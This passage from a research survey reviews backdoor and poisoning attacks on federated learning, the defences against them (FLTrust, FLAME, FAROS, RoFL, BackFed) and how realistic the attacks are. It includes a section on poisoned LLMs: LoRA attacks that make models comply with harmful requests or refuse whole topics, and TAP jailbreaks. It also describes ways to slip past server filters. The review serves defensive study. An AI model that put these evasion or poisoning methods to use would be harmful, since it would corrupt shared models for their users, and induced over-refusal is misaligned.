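An update that points opposite to the server's direction has no effect. A backdoored update can still score well because the attacker also trains on ordinary data. Suppose the attacker's rescaled update has length 1, with a part of length 0.9 along the server's direction and a part of length 0.44 at right angles to it that carries the backdoor. The update's similarity to the server's direction is 0.9, and the server includes both parts.

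In the experiments described earlier, FLTrust limited the pixel backdoors of Lian and colleagues but not the damage from PoisonedFL.

The main drawback is the need for trusted data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAROS* that keeping a clean dataset on the server contradicts the purpose of federated learning and is difficult in practice. The difficulty depends on the task. A company can pay people to label a few hundred photographs of road signs, but a server for ten hospitals may have no scans of its own. If the trusted data lack a rare group, honest clients from that group may also receive little weight.

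### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (2022) needs no trusted data. The server compares the directions of all the updates and keeps only the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients. This removes updates with an unusual direction. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length, which limits attackers who are still in the cluster, and adds noise in proportion to that length, which is meant to disrupt any remaining backdoor.

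In the PoiCGAN experiments, the combination worked well against label flipping and other older attacks, but much less well against PoiCGAN itself. It hardly affected SABLE on road signs. Both newer attacks bring the malicious model closer to honest models or to the global model, which makes clustering less useful.

FLAME's noise and discarded clients can also lower accuracy. In the PoisonedFL paper's CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, accuracy was about three points lower under FLAME than under the trimmed mean. FLAME also relies on honest clients being similar enough to form a cluster, so when their data differ greatly, the largest cluster may leave out many of them.

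### FAROS: adjusting the filter in every round

Hu and colleagues published FAROS in January 2026. It extends Scope, a defence that exaggerates differences between updates before looking for outliers. The server first normalises the updates, then replaces each entry x with

sign(x) · |x|^φ.

When φ is greater than 1, large entries grow relative to small ones. For example, an honest update with four entries of 0.5 and a malicious one with entries of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 0.96. With φ = 3, the similarity falls to 0.73, which makes the malicious update much easier to distinguish. An attacker could avoid this effect by spreading a change so evenly that no normalised entry stands out.

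Scope uses the same φ in every round. If φ is too high, unusual honest clients look malicious, and if it is too low, a subtle backdoor stays hidden. FAROS instead calculates

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−k · D),

where φ_max is the largest permitted value, k is a constant, and D measures how unevenly the updates are spread around their average direction. When the updates have similar distances from that direction, D is small and the server exaggerates differences strongly. When some lie much further away than others, φ moves toward 1. An attacker with two clients could exploit this by submitting one wild update to raise D, which would make the filter less sensitive to the other.

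The rest of the method selects the clients to keep.

1. The server adds up each update's cosine distances from all the others.
2. It takes the few updates with the smallest totals as a core set and averages them.
3. It keeps a fixed number of clients whose updates are closest to this average.
4. It averages the original updates of these clients, without the exaggeration.

Scope starts from a single update, so a bad choice of that update can make the filter fail. Starting from an average of several updates makes this less likely, but still relies on honest updates resembling one another.

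Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates in word prediction were almost at right angles to each other. If 15 honest clients submit updates at right angles to each other, and five attackers submit identical updates at right angles to the honest ones, each honest update has a total distance of 19 from the others and each malicious update has a total of 15. FAROS would then choose the attackers as its core set, although three quarters of the clients are honest. FoolsGold would penalise the same five clients because their updates are so similar.

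Hu and colleagues tested FAROS with 200 clients, 20 of them selected per round, on non-IID data. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The edge-case attacker uses PGD to stay close to the global model.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, model replacement | CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10, edge-case PGD | EMNIST, model replacement | EMNIST, constrain-and-scale | EMNIST, edge-case PGD |
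|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 65.2 | 13.9 | 63.7 | 95.7 | 53.2 | 88.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9 | 26.8 | 56.7 | 35.9 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| Clipping and weak noise | 19.1 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 51.5 | 85.0 |
| Scope | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 16.1 |
| FAROS | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

FAROS had the lowest attack success rate in every column. Its main-task accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than federated averaging's on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.6 points lower on EMNIST. Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against the constrain-and-scale attack on CIFAR-10, which fits the earlier finding that it tends to select models close to the global one.

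FAROS's lead over Scope is less certain, because the paper's text contradicts its tables. For the edge-case attack on EMNIST, the table gives 3.78% for FAROS and 16.12% for Scope, but the text gives 5.78% and 6.12%, so the advantage is either about 12 percentage points or about a third of a point. The added running time is 3% in the table and 14% in the text.

Hu and colleagues also tested the two additions separately on CIFAR-10. The edge-case attack's success rate was 6.0% under Scope, 8.2% with only the adjustable exponent, 6.9% with only the core set and 4.4% with both. They interpret this as synergy, but they give no range over repeated runs, so chance could explain differences of one or two points. They also used the attack settings from the work on Scope and did not test an attacker who adapts to FAROS.

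### Proofs that an update is small

FLTrust, FLAME and FAROS all compare individual updates, so they do not work under ordinary secure aggregation, which hides those updates. Norm clipping can still work if each client proves cryptographically that its update is within the norm limit, as Sun and colleagues suggested.

In *RoFL* (2021), each client commits to its update, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The client also submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update's size is within a limit but discloses nothing else about it. The server checks every proof and adds up only the updates that pass.

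With a limit of 10, the client in the earlier example could not produce a valid proof for its update of 25, while three clients with updates of 10 would all pass. The server can therefore distinguish between two cases that both add up to 30, without seeing any client's number. The proofs require extra computing and communication, which grow with the number of weights they cover.

A proof of an update's size doesn't show what the update does. The updates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have length 1, but they move the second weight in opposite directions. A size limit stops an attacker from replacing the model with one very large update, but the server has to set it high enough to accept honest clients with unusual data. An attacker can train a backdoor within that limit and give a valid proof of the update's size. The edge-case attacks against norm clipping succeeded this way, by adding small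 changes over many rounds.

*EIFFeL* (2022) extends the idea to other conditions a server can state in advance, such as similarity to a trusted reference update. A server could then apply a check like FLTrust's without seeing the updates. The server would reject an update that points away from the reference, but the backdoored update with a similarity of 0.9 would still pass.

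## Tests under realistic conditions (2022 to 2026)

Most of the experiments described so far used small federations, and researchers often chose the attacker's share of clients and the attack rounds to suit the method. Three groups have asked how dangerous these attacks remain when the attacker controls fewer clients and cannot choose when the server selects them.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), presented at a security conference in 2022, concluded that simple defences are enough to protect production systems. It studied only untargeted attacks, which lower the model's general accuracy.

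### How many phones an attacker could control

Earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning (a million of the keyboard's phones) and 0.01% for model poisoning (100,000). The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into the software on each phone, while a data poisoner only has to feed the phone false examples.

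At an estimated price of about $25 per suitable phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of the phones, but could probably control the server too.

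These limits come from expert surveys and discussions, so they are informed estimates rather than measurements. They also assume that the provider can keep out fake accounts. The PoisonedFL attack assumes the opposite, since its attacker uses only fake clients. The realistic share of attackers therefore depends largely on how well a provider can verify that a client is a real device.

### What simple defences withstood

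Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 or 50 selected per round, and tested stronger versions of the attacks. Their data poisoner relabels all its examples and adds noisy copies, because more false data produces a longer, more harmful update. Their model poisoner trains the global model to increase its loss, then scales the update to do as much damage as the server's rule allows. The table shows the global model's accuracy in percent under plain averaging.

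| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, data poisoning lowers accuracy by about five percentage points and model poisoning by about two, but the drops implied by the table are two and ten points, respectively.

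The results for model poisoning also make plain averaging look safer than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues record the highest accuracy the model reaches during training. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by as much as 10²⁰, and a single such update ruins the model. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the server would select one only two or three times in the 500 rounds on FEMNIST. The recorded accuracy therefore mainly reflects the model's performance before the first malicious update. A server would benefit from that accuracy only if it noticed the collapse and returned to an earlier model.

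The evidence for the defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at realistic shares of malicious clients, and in most tests this held even at 1%. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% model poisoners, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points under norm clipping and did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

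Norm clipping also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum. It measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question the need for more elaborate rules. They add that a server can counter data poisoning by limiting how much data each client contributes.

This conclusion does not apply to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it fails as an untargeted attack even without a defence. A backdoor only has to change a few predictions, so it needs a much smaller change to the model.

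However, the limits on the attacker's share do matter for backdoors. The edge-case attacks needed 0.5% to 1% of the clients, well above both limits. Model replacement in the Reddit experiment needed about eight of 83,293 clients, just under 0.01%, but that was without norm clipping.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in federations of banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They therefore tested only false data from customers or patients, which had no effect on a federation of 50 members, even under plain averaging. Although contracts make an attack by a member less likely, they would not reduce the damage it caused.

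### The odds of being selected

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues examined backdoors under realistic conditions. They assumed that 1% to 10% of clients were malicious, at least ten times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues set. They mainly objected that earlier work let malicious clients take part in fixed rounds, whereas a real server selects clients at random.

They illustrate this with two calculations for a federation in which the server selects ten of 100 clients per round. In the first, an attacker wants at least four malicious clients in a round with a probability of 99%. If a share p of all clients is malicious and the ten draws are independent, the probability of getting at least four is

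1 − Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, with the sum running over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the ten places. The result is 98.9% for p = 0.70 and 99.1% for p = 0.71, so the attacker needs 71 of the 100 clients. A real server would not select the same client twice in one round, which reduces the number to 69. Either way, the attacker would need to control most of the federation.

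The second calculation is for an attack that requires the same client to take part in five rounds in a row. The server selects a given client with a probability of 0.1 per round, so the probability of selecting that client in five particular rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Both calculations show that some experiments gave the attacker an implausible amount of opportunity, but many attacks need less. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server selects at least one of them in about 67% of rounds. The chance that it does so in all of five given consecutive rounds is about 13%. An attacker whose clients can take turns is therefore much less constrained than one who depends on a single client.

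### Unequal devices and different kinds of data

Chen and colleagues built a simulator, TFLlib, and used it to re-implement six backdoor attacks. Five appeared earlier in this report: model replacement, the distributed attack DBA, edge-case attacks, Neurotoxin and A3FL. In the sixth, CerP, several malicious clients coordinate their poisoned examples. TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks, but the paper reports no results for them.

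The tests used image, text and tabular data, while earlier work had mostly tested images. The image tasks used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. The text tasks were sorting news articles by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. The tabular tasks used shopping records and hospital discharge records from Texas.

Chen and colleagues compared an ideal federation with a more practical one. In the practical one, clients had different mixtures of classes, slower devices made fewer passes over their data, and poorly connected clients sometimes failed to deliver their updates. The share of malicious clients ranged from 1% to 10%, and the server used plain averaging without a defence. The researchers measured the average attack success rate over the last tenth of training and how much it fluctuated.

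Several attacks had success rates close to 100% on many datasets in the ideal federation, but results in the practical one depended heavily on the task.

- On the hospital records, edge-case attacks remained effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse.
- On the shopping records, DBA had a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement was largely ineffective.
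- On CIFAR-10 and both text tasks, several attacks still succeeded often.

Success rates also fluctuated strongly on both the image and tabular datasets, two of each, and adding malicious clients did not always raise them. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat. The most worrying attacks, such as the edge-case attack on the hospital records, stay effective without lowering ordinary accuracy.

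The evidence is preliminary. Chen and colleagues show the results only as curves, and they do not specify the triggers, the target labels, the share of poisoned examples or the scaling factors. They argue that a practical attacker would not scale its updates, because scaling harms ordinary accuracy. Without scaling, model replacement is little more than ordinary data poisoning, so its weakness in some of these tests would be unsurprising.

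The comparison also cannot show which condition weakened the attacks, because the paper defines the practical federation as differing from the ideal one in data, devices and connections at once. Chen and colleagues also credit random selection, but they do not test its effect separately.

### What federated learning platforms offer

The platform comparison by Chen and colleagues lists each platform's privacy features as well as the aggregation rules mentioned earlier. The table sorts the 14 platforms by whether the comparison lists a defence against poisoning and whether it lists secure aggregation.

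| | Secure aggregation | No secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning defence | IBM FL, Flower | FederatedScope (Alibaba) |
| No poisoning defence | FATE (WeBank), MindSpore Federated (Huawei), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedScale, FedML | TensorFlow Federated (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), FedLab, PFLlib |

Five of the nine industry platforms lack secure aggregation. This weakens the assumption, behind model replacement, that the server cannot see a suspiciously large update. A server that receives individual updates could clip them or run any of the detectors described earlier.

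However, six platforms list neither secure aggregation nor a poisoning defence, so their servers could check updates for attacks but may not do so. On platforms that use ordinary secure aggregation, most detectors cannot run, including the Krum rule, which IBM FL and Flower list alongside secure aggregation.

Platforms without secure aggregation can still hide updates. PySyft, FedLearner and FederatedScope list other cryptographic methods, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to add encrypted numbers. The other two industrial platforms without secure aggregation, TensorFlow Federated and FLUTE, list no encryption, and Chen and colleagues classify both as simulators. Every industrial platform they classify as suitable for real deployments offers some way to hide updates. Their table shows which features exist, but not which ones operators switch on.

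### Attacks and defences under one protocol

Papers on attacks and defences often use different federations, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested both under the same conditions. Ten percent of the clients were malicious, and the server selected clients at random. After the model had converged, the attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples for 300 rounds. Training then continued for another 300 rounds without the attackers. Unlike in several earlier tests, each malicious client had its own data.

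The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The server selected ten of 100 clients per round. The fixed trigger is a small white patch. IBA, which members of the BackFed team had developed, uses a neural network to generate the trigger. RLR is the defence that adjusts the server's learning rate.

| Server's rule | Fixed trigger | Split trigger (DBA) | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
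|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

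Norm clipping hardly affected the fixed trigger or the edge-case attack, because these attackers did not scale their updates. When the attackers submitted scaled updates in a single round, the success rate was 99.4% under plain averaging and zero under norm clipping. These results support both sides of the dispute over norm limits, because clipping stopped a sudden replacement of the model but not a backdoor that built up over many rounds.

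Krum had the opposite weakness. It limited the fixed trigger to 5.1% in the long attack but only to 75.8% in the single-round attack. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum favoured them.

The split trigger did worse than the fixed one. This agrees with the re-test by Lian and colleagues, who attribute most of the split trigger's reported advantage to the extra attackers. Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker result to random selection, since the original experiments had all the attackers take part together. With four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients selected per round, random selection would pick all four attackers about once in 18,700 rounds. When Dao and colleagues had the attackers take part together, the split trigger was more successful and lasted longer.

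A3FL and IBA, which optimise their triggers, defeated most of the defences, but their success rates overstate what the poisoning achieved. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client began poisoning it. They worked partly as adversarial examples, which a server cannot prevent by filtering updates. Both attacks require the malicious clients to share a trigger, which takes extra communication.

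RLR was the only rule in the table that reduced IBA's success, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. In a test on FEMNIST without an attacker, accuracy was 27.9% under RLR and 74.8% under plain averaging.

### Detectors that fail on another dataset

Dao and colleagues also counted how many malicious updates each detector caught. In CIFAR-10 rounds with malicious clients, FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates that carried the fixed trigger. Only 4.1% of the updates it excluded were malicious, compared with about 15% if it had chosen at random. FLAME therefore removed mainly honest clients, which may be why the attack did better under FLAME than under plain averaging.

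Multi-Krum caught 83% of these updates on CIFAR-10, and Dao and colleagues call it the best detector. They had given it the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not know. On FEMNIST, where each client held one writer's characters, it caught only 26.3%. DeepSight, a detector that analyses and clusters the submitted models, caught 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST. An operator who relies on results from a different kind of data could easily choose the wrong detector.

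False alarms were also common. In FEMNIST rounds without an attacker, FLAME flagged 39.3% of updates. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the global model to reveal backdoors, flagged 99.1%. If only 0.01% of clients are malicious, almost every round of a phone federation has no attacker, so even a much lower false alarm rate would exclude many more honest clients than malicious ones.

How long the backdoor lasted also depended on the conditions. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the fixed trigger's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack, compared with only 48 on FEMNIST. A higher server learning rate made the model both learn and forget the backdoor faster. Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether the malicious clients shared training data. When their data differed, their backdoor updates used different weights, so together they changed more of the weights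 that honest clients also use.

Some published results may also depend on programming errors. Dao and colleagues report that most attack code adds the trigger after the image has been preprocessed, although a real attacker can change only the original image. They also found that A3FL's code allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and correcting this made the attack much weaker.

BackFed's server selects clients realistically, but the attacker controls an unrealistic number of them. Its Reddit test has 83,293 clients, so a 10% share means more than 8,000 malicious ones. With that many and no defences, model replacement's success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, on both Reddit posts and tweets.

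### Poisoned language models

Recent studies also examine poisoning in large language models, which clients usually fine-tune instead of training from scratch. Clients can send less data by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a much larger weight matrix. The server combines only the small matrices. An attacker can use them to change how the model answers, for example by making it comply with harmful requests.

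*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes such an attack on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When 20% of the clients were malicious, the global model became significantly less safe and produced more harmful content, and larger shares of malicious clients did more damage. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters showed the same trend. The malicious and honest LoRA updates formed separable groups, which the proposed defence uses to filter out malicious clients. An attacker who knows about the filter could try to make malicious updates look more like honest ones, as attackers have done with image classifiers.

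Attackers can also make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on examples of refusals to discuss a chosen topic, and the global model learns to refuse that topic. The refusal rate rose with the share of malicious clients. When 20% of clients were malicious, the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, which could reveal the attack. This happened partly because fewer clients were contributing ordinary instructions and safety examples.

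Similar damage can happen without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters that honest clients had unknowingly trained on toxic data. The model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 24% to 44%. Prompts from TAP, an automated method for getting around a model's safety training, succeeded 77% of the time. When each client first filtered its data with a small classifier, compliance with unsafe requests fell to 25%. The filter helps honest clients, but a malicious client could switch it off.

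A 20% share is again far above the limits proposed for phones. In a federation of ten companies, 20% is two members, so these results are more relevant to small groups of organisations.

### Honest training as a defence

Random selection also gives honest clients time to undo an attack. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect mathematically in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*. In their setting, a model's owner gives each training step to a single outside trainer. Unlike in ordinary federated learning, there is no averaging, and the trainers do not keep their data private.

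Suppose f of n trainers are malicious, so that the owner selects a malicious one with probability p = f/n if every trainer is equally likely. The attacker needs τ (tau) malicious steps to insert the backdoor. Seddik and colleagues consider two extremes. If honest steps do not undo partial progress, the attack takes

τ/p

steps on average. If every honest step erases all progress, the attacker needs τ malicious steps in a row, which by the standard formula for such runs takes

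(1 − p^τ) / (p^τ · (1 − p))

steps on average. With 10% malicious trainers and τ = 5, the first formula gives 50 steps and the second about 111,000. The second extreme corresponds to the five-round example by Chen and colleagues. How fast honest training erases a partly built backdoor therefore matters as much as the number of attackers.

Once the backdoor works, enough consecutive honest steps will remove it. The owner also checks some steps with a resource-intensive verification method and selects trainers less often if they fail a check. Seddik and colleagues prove that, with these defences, the attacker's chance of success approaches zero over time. In their experiments, checking 10% of the steps was enough to suppress backdoors without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy.

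Only part of this applies to federated learning. A server cannot repeat a client's training to check it, because the client keeps its data. Updates from honest clients can still remove a backdoor, but the speed varies. In the BackFed tests on CIFAR-10, A3FL's backdoor stayed above 50% success for 299 of the 300 rounds after the attack. Seddik and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know when training will end, since otherwise they could poison the last few steps. Operators of federated systems could likewise keep the final round secret and continue training with trusted clients before release.

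### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents the poisoning of a deployed federated system. Shejwalkar and colleagues name Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models as real uses of federated learning, but describe no attack on them. Chen and colleagues simulated their experiments, although their title includes "in the wild", and Dao and colleagues also used simulations. Shi and colleagues ran their earlier tests on real federated learning software, using four open-source platforms, but not on a live service.

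These studies did not look for real attacks, so they cannot rule them out. A company that discovered an attack might not disclose it, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might go unnoticed. Outside researchers also have little to examine because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, data from real federated systems are proprietary.
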